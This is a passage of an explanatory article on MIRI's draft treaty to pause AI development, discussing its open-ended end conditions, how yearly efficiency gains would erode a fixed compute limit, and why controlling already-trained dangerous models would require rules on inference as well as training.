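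MIRI's draft treaty would stay in force until conditions improved, possibly for decades. Its suggested conditions include years of success in research on controlling AI and strong protection against misuse. These conditions are closer to a treaty's purpose than a fixed end date, but governments could argue for years about whether they had been met. Finke rates conditions of this kind as the most accurate option but gives them only a medium score for verifiability.

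Over five years, better methods could loosen a fixed compute limit more than any vote would. If efficiency improved 3x a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that period would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, which is more than three times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. At 6x a year, the equivalent would be 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Without research restrictions or scheduled reductions, the limit might therefore lose most of its effect while Finke's organisation was still discussing whether to relax it.

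Tightening a limit also does not affect models that already exist. MIRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that governments must stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control inference as well, which would require more intrusive inspections. By OpenAI's classification, GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for hacking less than a year later. If governments accept that classification, a treaty signed now would need rules for running such models as well as for training new ones.
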